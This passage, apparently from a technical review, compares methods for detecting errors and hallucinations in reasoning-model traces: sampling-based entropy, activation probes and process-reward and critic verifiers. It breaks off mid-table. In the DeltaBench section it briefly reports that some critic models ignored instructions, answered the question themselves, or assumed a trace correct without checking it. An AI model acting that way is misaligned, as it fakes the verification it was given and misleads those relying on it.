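| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.7 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 58.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61.1 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 60.8 | 73.8 | 82.0 | 61.6 | 85.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.2 | 78.5 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 91.0 |
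| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 51.7 | 81.6 | 52.5 | 83.1 |

Semantic entropy scores about 20 points lower on the reasoning models than on Qwen, but reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. When Qwen reasoned step by step, the detector's score rose on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and NQ-Open and fell only on SQuAD, from 86% to 77%.

The models also differ. The closest comparison is between Qwen reasoning step by step and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek trained from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The AUROC of semantic entropy drops from 84% to 61% between the two, but DeepSeek's training changed the model's knowledge, errors and style of answering as well as the length of its traces. Asking a model whether its own answer is true gave equally uneven results, with an AUROC of 41% to 59% for the three distilled models, 83% for GLM-Z1 and 78% for QwQ.

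SINdex lost only 5 points in the same comparison. It used the same sampled answers as semantic entropy, so those answers still contained a useful signal that semantic entropy missed.

One likely reason is the clustering. Wang, Su and colleagues lowered SINdex's similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 because the outputs were long, and found that it did markedly worse at 0.95. Mutual entailment is even stricter about extra detail. "Paris" and "Paris, which has been the capital for centuries" give the same answer, but the shorter one doesn't entail the longer one. SelfCheckGPT also uses an entailment model, but it looks for contradictions instead of forming clusters. It scored 74% to 85% on the five models for which semantic entropy scored 60% to 65%.

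The other possible reason is that semantic entropy weighted the answers by their token probabilities in this experiment, while SINdex counted them. Reasoning may have made those probabilities less informative, as it does for answer entropy. Running discrete semantic entropy on the same answers would separate the two explanations, but Wang, Su and colleagues don't report that test. The test would also have worked for DeepSeek-R1, which they left out because its provider didn't supply the probabilities.

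Results from other reasoning models suggest that comparing answers can still work well. Althoubi computed the entropy of eight final answers per problem, matching them exactly as numbers or option letters, which avoided errors from a clustering model. The average AUROC over five question sets was between 83% and 88% for every model, including four reasoning models. Anyone adapting semantic entropy to mathematics should therefore extract the final answers and compare them exactly before trying a more elaborate measure.

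Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) report a more modest result in *SELFDOUBT*. They tested semantic entropy with ten samples on seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 74% and ranged from 65% to 87%. Lucky guesses limit how well any such detector can do on multiple-choice questions, so this average isn't directly comparable with results on TriviaQA.

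### The cost of sampling

All these methods need several outputs, and each output from a reasoning model includes a trace. Wang, Su and colleagues timed 100 questions on one graphics processor, using the 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model.

| Method | Average time per question (seconds) | Increase over one output |
|---|---|---|
| One output, no detector | 30.9 | |
| SINdex | 43.3 | 40% |
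| RACE | 46.2 | 49% |
| Raw-trace agreement | 47.7 | 54% |

The increase is small because the processor generated all six outputs in parallel. A customer who pays by the token would pay about six times as much. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 6,300 tokens per problem in Althoubi's experiment, so ten samples would take about 63,000 tokens. Using fewer samples saves money but weakens the signal. RACE and SINdex both improved with more samples, up to about 11.

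In Pandey and colleagues' tests, asking the model once for its confidence as a percentage worked about as well as computing semantic entropy from ten samples. The average AUROC was 75% for the single question and 74% for semantic entropy, which took about ten times as much compute.

The paper's own method, SELFDOUBT, reached 79% from a single output. It divides the number of expressions of doubt in the trace, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". A trace with six expressions of doubt and two checking phrases scores 6 / 3 = 2. SELFDOUBT then combines this ratio with the stated confidence. A quarter of the traces contained no expression of doubt, and 96% of those led to correct answers.

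Such counts may partly measure length, since a longer trace has more room for doubt. Althoubi found that the number of hedging words predicted errors by Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 81%, which fell to 47% after he removed the effect of length. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, the ratio scored 75% and trace length alone scored 70%, so length probably doesn't explain all of the ratio's success there. They tested only multiple-choice questions and warn that a model or prompt that suppresses hedging could distort the score.

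## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

Probes avoid the extra computation of sampling, and they can work even if the model's output contains no expression of doubt. Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a layer, a token and a set of labels, and there are many activations to choose from. OPT-6.7B, an early open model, produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers.

Probes can fail on reasoning traces for two reasons. In a transfer failure, the pattern a probe learns from short answers doesn't hold in traces. In a representation failure, the activations also carry information about everything before the current step, which obscures the signal about that step. Training on traces can fix a transfer failure. Fixing a representation failure requires a better way to extract the signal, if the activations still contain it.

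### How to train a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early probe, SAPLMA, that researchers still use as a baseline. They proceeded in four stages:

1. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and a number from another row makes it false.
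2. They fed each sentence to OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 and recorded the activations at its final word, from one of five layers.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict from these activations whether the sentence was true.
4. They tested the network on a topic they had left out of its training.

Half of the test sentences were false, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With Llama 2, the middle layer gave the best average accuracy, 83%, and the last layer the worst, 71%. With OPT, the best layer reached 71%.

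The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and rose to at most 71% when Azaria and Mitchell raised the threshold for calling a sentence true from 0.5 to about 0.9. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th. The probe therefore needed a different layer and threshold for the model's own writing than for templated sentences, even though both tests used single sentences.

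Azaria and Mitchell expected more trouble with longer responses, where the activations may reflect both correct and incorrect statements. They suggested subtracting the activations recorded after the previous statement from the current ones, but did not test this.

Later studies use the name SAPLMA for different probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) follows the original closely, reading the final token at the best of six layers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses the last layer by default, which performed worst on the original test sentences. A low score for "SAPLMA" may therefore be due to the implementation.

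Many newer probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. One reason to prefer them, given in *Grounding Probes* (2026), is that a linear probe can only detect what the activations already encode in a simple form, whereas a larger network may compute the answer itself.

### Which token to use

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and then used another model to find the exact answer in each response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the exact answer is "Hartford". They trained linear probes on activations from different positions. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent, for two small models from 2023 and 2024:

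| Position | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 76 | 72 | 77 | 72 |
| Last token of the response | 71 | 74 | 81 | 82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 85 | 92 | 83 | 95 |

For Mistral on mathematics, the detector scored 18 points lower when it used the end of the response instead of the exact answer. This loss is hard to avoid inside a reasoning trace, because a step may contain several results or none.

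The probe in the first row reads activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. A probe that reads a trace could get much of its AUROC the same way, by recognizing hard questions instead of wrong steps.

### Probes rarely carry over to a different task

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 50%, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for truth. The researchers scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, so 40% counted as 60%. A much simpler detector, which takes the lowest output score among the answer's tokens, did about as well in most cases. Probes had a clear advantage only when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as when both were sets of factual questions.

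Studies disagree about whether more varied training data would help. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found no transfer between tasks and suggested that either each probe had learned quirks of its own dataset or no consistent signal exists. If the probes had learned quirks, training on many tasks should help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that it did, and interprets this as evidence of a shared representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes the opposite, because probes trained on different tasks had little similarity and combining several did not make them generalize reliably.

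*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length more directly, though on factual prose of several paragraphs rather than reasoning traces. Its probes look for fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not, and every token in an entity received that entity's label.

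Such labels can mark correct tokens as wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore shifts gradually from using every token's score to using only the highest score in each entity. This teaches the detector to give at least one token in a fabricated entity a high score, and to give no token in a correct entity a high score.

The labels were also noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In texts with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of unchanged entities.

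The main probes were trained on about 25,000 outputs from five models, roughly 22,000 long texts and 3,000 TriviaQA answers. They took activations from a layer 95% of the way through the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe's AUROC was 87% on long texts, compared with 71% for semantic entropy, and 95% on TriviaQA, compared with 81%.

In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on short answers and others only on long texts. On long texts, the probes trained on short answers scored about 10 points lower than those trained on long texts, and training on more short answers didn't close the gap. On short answers, the probes trained on long texts scored less than 5 points lower than those trained on short answers. One likely reason for the larger gap on long texts is that each TriviaQA answer has a single labelled entity, so a probe trained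 on these answers never has to find one wrong name among many correct ones.

Changing the model mattered less than changing the type of text. A probe's AUROC on text written by a different model was usually within 2 to 4 points of its AUROC on its own model's text. This experiment used a stronger version of the probe, which also trains small adjustments to the model.

The mixed training data contained no mathematics, but the linear probes reached 84% and 86% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. That is encouraging for reasoning traces, but each solution received only one score, the highest of any token, and one label for its answer, so the result doesn't show whether the probes can find the wrong step. Neither model was a reasoning model.

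### A probe for single steps

Lu and colleagues trained their probes on reasoning traces, which avoids the transfer problem but not the representation problem. Their questions came from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They used three small models, but only the distilled DeepSeek model is a reasoning model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
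|---|---|---|---|
| Usable traces (approximate) | 2,500 | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| Average steps per trace | 23 | 18 | 32 |
| Steps that introduce an error (%) | 39 | 36 | 14 |
| Steps at which the trace has gone wrong as a whole (%) | 59 | 51 | 28 |
| Wrong final answers (%) | 73 | 67 | 48 |

The labelling prompt for Claude 4.5 included a note on whether the final answer was right.

#### Why averaging over the trace hides new errors

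A common way to give a probe several tokens is to average their activations. If the average covers the whole trace so far, each new step changes it less than the one before. With steps of equal length, the second step makes up half of the average when it is added, the tenth makes up 10%, and the 32nd about 3%, so an error in step 32 barely changes the probe's input. Summing the activations instead has a similar effect, because each step adds about the same amount to a growing total. Lu and colleagues call this saturation.

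Their probe therefore averages only the tokens in the current step. Earlier steps still have some influence, since a token's activations depend on all the text before it.

Averaging within a step causes a milder version of the same problem. Lu and colleagues treat each token's activations as the sum of contributions from that token and the earlier ones in the step. In a step of L tokens, token k's contribution is therefore present from token k onward, which gives it a weight of 1 − (k − 1)/L in the average. The weight falls from 1 for the first token to 1/L for the last.

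To correct for this, they give token j a weight proportional to exp((j − 1)/(L − 1)), so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. This is the effect in a step of five tokens:

| Token that adds the information | Weight in a plain average | Weight in the new average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

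The correction is small. In the hay example, the error in "In a week they eat 72 × 7 = 514 kg" comes near the end, where it still gets little weight.

#### Results for single steps

All of the probes in this comparison learned from the same step labels. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Probe | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD, which looks for a general direction of truth in the activations | 60.4 | 57.5 | 68.3 |
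| Average over the whole trace so far | 82.3 | 81.0 | 90.4 |
| SAPLMA | 82.8 | 82.0 | 90.9 |
| New probe | 87.8 | 86.7 | 93.3 |

SAPLMA scored 82% to 91%, so this old method seems to work reasonably well on steps once it has been retrained. It may do better than the table shows, because Lu and colleagues describe it as averaging over all tokens, whereas Azaria and Mitchell used only the final word. When Lu and colleagues tried a probe on each step's last token, it reached 85.5% with Llama. That probe therefore achieves more than half of the new probe's gain over the whole-trace average without any special weighting.

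Activations also held more information than token probabilities. A probe that received only statistics of the probabilities in each step scored 74.7% with Llama.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. For the DeepSeek model, the new probe had an accuracy of 92.7% and an F1 score of 67%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of errors found. If 14% of the test steps were wrong, as in the full dataset, these figures imply that the probe found only a little over half of the errors, although about nine in ten of its alarms were correct.

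The choice of layer made little difference. With the DeepSeek model, layer 2 reached 90% and the best layer 93%. Lu and colleagues attribute the small gap to combining many tokens. But a model has done little processing by layer 2, so the wording of a step may already predict much of its label.

### Why AUROC falls along the trace while F1 rises

Lu and colleagues divided Llama's traces into thirds. From the first third to the last, AUROC fell from about 89% to 82% and accuracy from about 89% to 74%, while F1 rose from below 35% to nearly 78%.

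The measures diverge because errors are much more common late in a trace. AUROC does not depend on the share of wrong steps. F1 does, and it also depends on the threshold, which stayed at 0.5 throughout. Precision was about 75% in every third, while recall rose from about a third to more than 80%. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 steps:

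| | Early third | Late third |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 14 | 55 |
| Wrong steps flagged | 5 | 44 |
| Right steps flagged | 2 | 15 |
| Share of right steps flagged | 2% | 33% |

The probe flags far more steps late in the trace. It catches more errors, which raises F1, but it also flags a third of the correct steps. Someone who looked only at F1 would conclude that detection improves as the model reasons, when the probe is in fact getting worse at telling wrong steps from right ones. (The reported precision and recall give an early F1 of about 45%, not below 35%, so one of the early figures is probably wrong. F1 rises in either case.)

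The same trend inflates an AUROC computed over all steps together. By these estimates, a detector based only on which third of the trace a step came from would score about 70%. Reporting AUROC separately for each part of the trace avoids this inflation. A stricter test would compare each wrong step only with correct steps from the same trace, which would also prevent a probe from scoring higher by recognizing hard questions.

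Saturation can't fully explain the decline, because the AUROC also fell for probes that used only the current step. Lu and colleagues think errors become harder to distinguish as the context grows. Late errors may also differ in kind from early ones, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Tracking whether the whole trace has gone wrong

Lu and colleagues trained another probe to estimate at each step whether the trace as a whole has gone wrong. It takes as input the activations for the current step and the score from the step probe.

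Its training penalizes a low whole-trace score when the step score is high. If the step score is s and the whole-trace score is p, the penalty is s² × (s − p)² when s is higher than p, and zero otherwise. A step score of 0.9 with a whole-trace score of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.20, while scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.01. Nothing forces the whole-trace score down after one good step, so it can stay high until the model has recovered. In the example traces, it rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps.

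Averaged over all steps, this probe's AUROC was 87% to 88% for all three models. At the last step, where the label depends on the final answer, the results were much less even:

| Probe | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole trace | 61.1 | 78.7 | 91.3 |
| New probe | 72.7 | 81.1 | 92.2 |

The probe's 78% accuracy on Llama is weaker than it looks, because 73% of Llama's answers were wrong and flagging every trace would have given an accuracy of about 73%. Good results on steps therefore don't guarantee good results on answers, even when the same study trains both probes on the same traces.

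### Reading the answer after the trace

A probe can also use only the activations of the final answer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested whether the trace helps such a probe. They extracted activations for the same Qwen3-8B answers to TruthfulQA with and without the trace in front of them. The results varied by layer, and in some layers the trace made detection worse. Because the answers were identical, harder errors can't explain those losses.

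Their method, ARS, uses the trace to find out how stable the answer is. It trains in four stages:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. A program takes the activations at the trace's last token, adds random noise, and lets the model continue to a new answer. It does this six times.
3. The model judges whether each new answer agrees with the original.
4. ARS learns a linear map that shortens the answer's activations to 512 numbers. The map brings the original answer close to answers that agree with it and moves it away from the others.

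The loss for the last stage is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the original answer's similarity to an agreeing answer, each s⁻ is its similarity to a disagreeing one, and τ sets how strongly differences count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one answer of each kind. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If the map reduces the second similarity to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.001.

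An ordinary probe then scores the 512 numbers. Learning the map requires no correctness labels, and a new question needs only one output because the noise is used only in training.

The end of the trace is a good place for the noise because the model has finished reasoning but hasn't begun to answer. Noise added earlier disrupts the remaining reasoning, and noise added inside the answer comes after words that already restrict what can follow. Editing the text of the trace worked less well than adding noise. On TruthfulQA, a supervised probe reached 84% with noise, 79% when Zhang and colleagues masked parts of the trace, and 49% when the model paraphrased it.

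These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B, in percent, with two kinds of probe:

| Probe | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, with ARS | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, with ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, which needs no labels | 66.9 | 86.6 | 55.6 | 78.7 |
| Supervised probe | 78.7 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 78.2 |

With ARS, AUROC reached 86.6%, about 8 points above the best ordinary probe in the table, a supervised probe that scored 78.7%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize a 20-point gain, which is measured from a lower baseline. The test set had only about 200 questions. Still, *Reasoning Denoiser* reached nearly the same AUROC on the same model and question set by removing uninformative steps, so the results of two quite different methods suggest a similar amount of recoverable signal.

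ARS did well on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. But it learns from answers that change under noise, so it might still miss mistakes the model makes every time, as sampling does. Testing it directly on repeated errors would settle this.

Zhang and colleagues also report that ARS carries over to new data. A map learned on GSM8K gave an AUROC of 87.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 91.6% for a map learned on TriviaQA itself. But a supervised probe trained on TriviaQA reached 86.6% without a map. If the probe in the transfer test was also trained on TriviaQA labels, the GSM8K map added only about one point.

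### The Reasoning Score

Another approach measures how activations change from layer to layer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, convert the activations of several late layers into predictions of the next token, as if each were the last layer. Their Reasoning Score is the average difference between these predictions and the model's actual one. If the late layers all predict the same token with the same probability, the score is close to zero, which Sun and colleagues interpret as shallow pattern-matching. A high score means the late layers changed the prediction substantially.

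A test of this interpretation added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. Steps in which the remark misled the model had lower scores than other steps. Very high scores were also a bad sign, because they often occurred at steps that replaced something correct with an error.

Their detector, RHD, combines four measurements of a trace:

- the average Reasoning Score
- how much the score varies in the early steps
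- how much attention later steps pay to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores
- how closely the score follows perplexity

*Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026) reports AUROCs of 65% to 80% for RHD on its own test set, across two distilled DeepSeek models and three subjects. When Zhang and colleagues ran RHD on two other models and four other question sets, it scored only 51% to 62%. The lower scores suggest that the patterns RHD uses depend heavily on the setting, but they don't refute the original result, because the models, questions and labels all differed.

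### Whether the signal is missing or badly read

The ARS results help answer this question because the ARS map is linear. A linear map can discard information but cannot add any, so whatever a probe finds in the 512 numbers was already in the original activations. The clearest case is the distilled DeepSeek model on TriviaQA, where an ordinary supervised probe scored 49%, no better than guessing, and the same type of probe scored 87% after the map. The signal was therefore in the original activations. Since thousands of training questions were available, the ordinary probe probably failed because of how it was trained.

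Activations can point to a correct answer when the model usually gives a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to choose among them. For some groups of questions on which Mistral's answers did not favor the correct one, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites a similar result from Mehrafarin and colleagues, who recovered correct answers from the activations of reasoning traces that ended in wrong ones.

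Most of the loss on traces therefore seems to come from reading the signal badly, by using the wrong token, averaging over too much text, or training on the wrong material. The exception is the decline late in the trace, which persisted with every way of combining tokens that Lu and colleagues compared. Some of the signal may fade there, but a probe's failure can't prove that, since a better probe might still find it.

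All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments on long traces used models with at most 14 billion.

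## Verifiers that read the trace

A verifier needs only the text of a trace, not the model activations that a probe requires. Anyone who can see the trace can therefore run one, even if a company keeps the model on its own servers. The two main kinds are process reward models, which developers train to score every step, and critics, which are general language models prompted to find the errors in a solution. Both did well on short, tidy solutions but much worse when researchers first tried them on raw reasoning traces.

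### How process reward models learn to score steps

A process reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next token, is replaced with a new one. The new layer outputs a number at the end of each step that estimates whether the step is right. The model reads the solution only once, so scoring takes little compute.

Training requires a label for every step. For PRM800K, a large early dataset, people read model-written solutions to competition problems and marked each step as good, neutral or bad. This is slow, so many developers estimate the labels instead. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, learned from estimates of the chance of reaching the correct final answer from each step, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains. The estimate takes three stages:

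1. Cut the solution after the step.
2. Let a model finish it several times.
3. Take the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models therefore measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. The slip in step 6 of the hay trace shows the difference. With 15 kg bales, most continuations would end in the wrong number of bales, so the step would rightly get a low label. With 20 kg bales, the slip doesn't change the answer, so the same wrong step would get a high label. Step 3 might also get a high label, because a capable model notices that 18 cows are too many and corrects the result.

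Such labels become less reliable as models get better at recovering from errors. QwQ-32B, for example, usually recovered from the errors that von Recum and colleagues inserted, so labeling steps by sampled continuations would mark most of those errors as correct.

### How critics work

A critic receives the problem, the solution split into numbered steps, and an instruction to find the errors. It needs no training on step labels. It can also redo a calculation or try a counterexample before it gives a verdict, whereas a process reward model has to score the step immediately. Critics are therefore slower and use more compute, and their results depend on the prompt.

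### Finding the first error in a tidy solution

*ProcessBench* tests both kinds of verifier on 3,400 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. The verifier must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error have no labels, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a step that builds on an earlier error is itself wrong.

The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that accepts 95% of the correct solutions but finds the error in 10% of the incorrect ones scores 18%, although the ordinary average is 52.5%. *ProcessBench* calls this measure F1. Pandit and colleagues call it balanced F1, which distinguishes it from the usual F1 of precision and recall.

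Math-Shepherd scored 31.5%, and a model of the same size trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5%. Human labels seem to help, but the two process reward models also started from different language models. Automatic labels can work well in large numbers. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists a score of 73.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on about 1.5 million automatically labelled examples. GPT-4o, used as a critic, scored 61.9%, and the best critic, the early reasoning model o1-mini, scored 87.9%.

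None of the twelve models that wrote the solutions was a reasoning model, and the solutions averaged only five to nine steps, so a high score shows little about how well a verifier works on raw traces.

### DeltaBench, an early test on raw traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., February 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test set of 1,236 traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens.

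GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each trace into an average of 16 sections, each covering one subtask. People with a master's or doctorate in the subject then marked whether each section was correct, was useful, and contained a reflection that worked. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless.

A verifier has to find all the wrong sections in a trace. Its score is the F1 of precision and recall for each trace, averaged across traces.

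| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench, balanced F1 (%) | DeltaBench, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic | not tested | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | not tested | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | not tested | 28.4 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 87.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 73.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 26.4 |
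| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.1 | 2.2 |

The two columns use different formulas, so the drop across a row doesn't measure how much worse a verifier got. The change in ranking is more informative, since o1-mini scored far above GPT-4o on ProcessBench but 11 points below it on DeltaBench.

Some of these failures had little to do with recognizing errors. He and colleagues examined the weaker critics and found that DeepSeek's distilled models often answered the question instead of checking the trace. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview also sometimes ignored the instructions, and o1-preview tended to assume a trace was correct without examining it thoroughly. Better prompts might have prevented some of these failures.

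Critics also did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000, while process reward models stayed at about the same low level. He and colleagues attribute this difference to critics having to take in the whole trace at once, whereas process reward models go through it section by section. But harder problems usually produce longer traces, so the critics' decline may partly reflect harder errors. Padding a trace with harmless text, without changing its errors, would separate the effect of length from the effect of harder errors.

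DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. The blind spots that caused its errors may also keep it from detecting them, but its errors may also be harder for any critic to find. Only 3% of them were calculation errors, compared with 18% for QwQ, and most critics found calculation errors the easiest to detect. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of two other models, but GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to find in general. A fair test of self-checking would compare several critics on the same traces.

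### Why success on tidy solutions does not carry over

Subject matter explains little of the low scores. The two Qwen process reward models specialize in mathematics, yet they scored lower on DeltaBench's mathematics traces (30% and 24%) than on its general reasoning traces (34% and 36%).

#### Training on straight-line solutions

A reasoning model usually writes a long, disorderly trace before a short, orderly response. The trace revisits earlier steps, tries alternatives and drops assumptions, which the response rarely does. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang et al., 2025) points out that most process reward models had been trained only on text like the response.

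In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on 1,000 problems. The two models' trace scores overlapped heavily, while their response scores were easier to tell apart. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much the traces really differed in quality.

In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues used the process reward model's scores to select 1,000 of 59,000 examples, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them. The trained model solved 77.0% of the problems in MATH-500 when the examples were selected by their trace scores and 77.8% when they were selected by their response scores, a difference of four problems. It solved 68.4% when the examples were chosen at random. The trace scores were therefore useful, even though the process reward model had trouble with traces.

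#### Steps after the first error

Datasets treat these steps differently. ProcessBench leaves them unlabelled, and some of PRM800K's test solutions end at the first error. Pandit and colleagues mark a step as wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake. For the hay trace, ProcessBench's rule would stop at step 3, which the model repairs immediately, and miss step 6, which causes the wrong answer. Pandit and colleagues' rule would mark steps 3, 6, 7 and 8. A verifier that learned from labels that stop at the first error has no basis for judging step 7.

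A verifier that carries errors forward can also spread its own false positives. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes traces in which a detector wrongly flagged one early statement and then flagged a long run of later steps that depended on it.

#### Backtracking

Many process reward models are based on the assumption that a solution is correct only if every step is. This works for tidy solutions but not for traces in which the model corrects itself. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same assumption in its training method, so it covers only reasoning without backtracking. It sketches an extension that would treat reasoning as a graph in which later steps can change or delete earlier claims.

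A process reward model may also give the correction itself a low score, because phrases such as "That is too many" are rare in tidy solutions. This plausibly explains some of the low scores, but it is inferred from the differences between reasoning traces and tidy solutions, not from a count of corrections that a verifier marked as errors.

#### Cut-offs

A process reward model gives each step a score, so the user has to choose a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. For the Skywork models, the ProcessBench team chose the cut-off that worked best on school mathematics. Skywork-PRM-7B then scored 71% on those problems and 21% on the hardest olympiad set. Some of that drop may come from using a cut-off chosen on easier problems.

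He et al. expected cut-offs from short solutions to fail on long traces, so they flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. If the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.5. If both are 0.3, the cut-off is 0, and a model whose scores range from 0 to 1 can't flag anything because no score falls below it.

They also tried setting the cut-off at the lowest 5% of scores, and they measured how often the lowest-scoring section of a trace was wrong, which requires no cut-off.

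| Process reward model | F1, one standard deviation below average (%) | F1, lowest 5% of scores (%) | Lowest-scoring section is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek data | 12.0 | 30.9 | 12.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2.2 | 23.5 | 31.6 |

With the second cut-off, the best process reward model beats GPT-4-turbo's 40.8%. He et al. rejected this cut-off because it forces every model to flag a fixed share of the text, which they think makes process reward models look better than they are. The share must have been larger than 5% of the sections. With 16 sections per trace, flagging 5% of them would mean less than one flag per trace, too few to produce the reported 74% recall at 40% precision. The 5% may refer to smaller units, such as paragraphs.

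Skywork-PRM-7B has a very low score in the first column, but the section it rated lowest was wrong in nearly a third of the traces. By that measure it was much better than the Llama model, even though the Llama model's F1 was more than five times as high. DeltaBench's low scores for process reward models are therefore partly due to a flaw in the test. Even so, the section that the best model rated lowest was correct about half the time.

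### How far newer critics have closed the gap

Pandit and colleagues made a harder test, Hard2Verify, in October 2025. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps. When judging single steps, GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%. Many weaker critics accepted nearly every step and so scored far below the 50% that a coin toss for each step would achieve.

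Small verifiers still struggle with these proofs. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a model's activations to control how strict it is. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3% on ProcessBench, but its reasoning version scored only 33.4% on Hard2Verify.

Hard2Verify's solutions are difficult but polished, with about nine steps each, so they don't test whether a verifier can follow a raw trace. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the same critics on Hard2Verify and DeltaBench. In one of its systems, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b list errors separately and then discuss them. The table's figures for the share of correct steps flagged and the share of unmarked sections flagged are calculated from the reported recall and balanced accuracy.

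| Critic | Hard2Verify: wrong steps found (%) | Hard2Verify: correct steps flagged (%) | DeltaBench: marked sections found (%) | DeltaBench: other sections flagged (%) | DeltaBench, F1 (%) |
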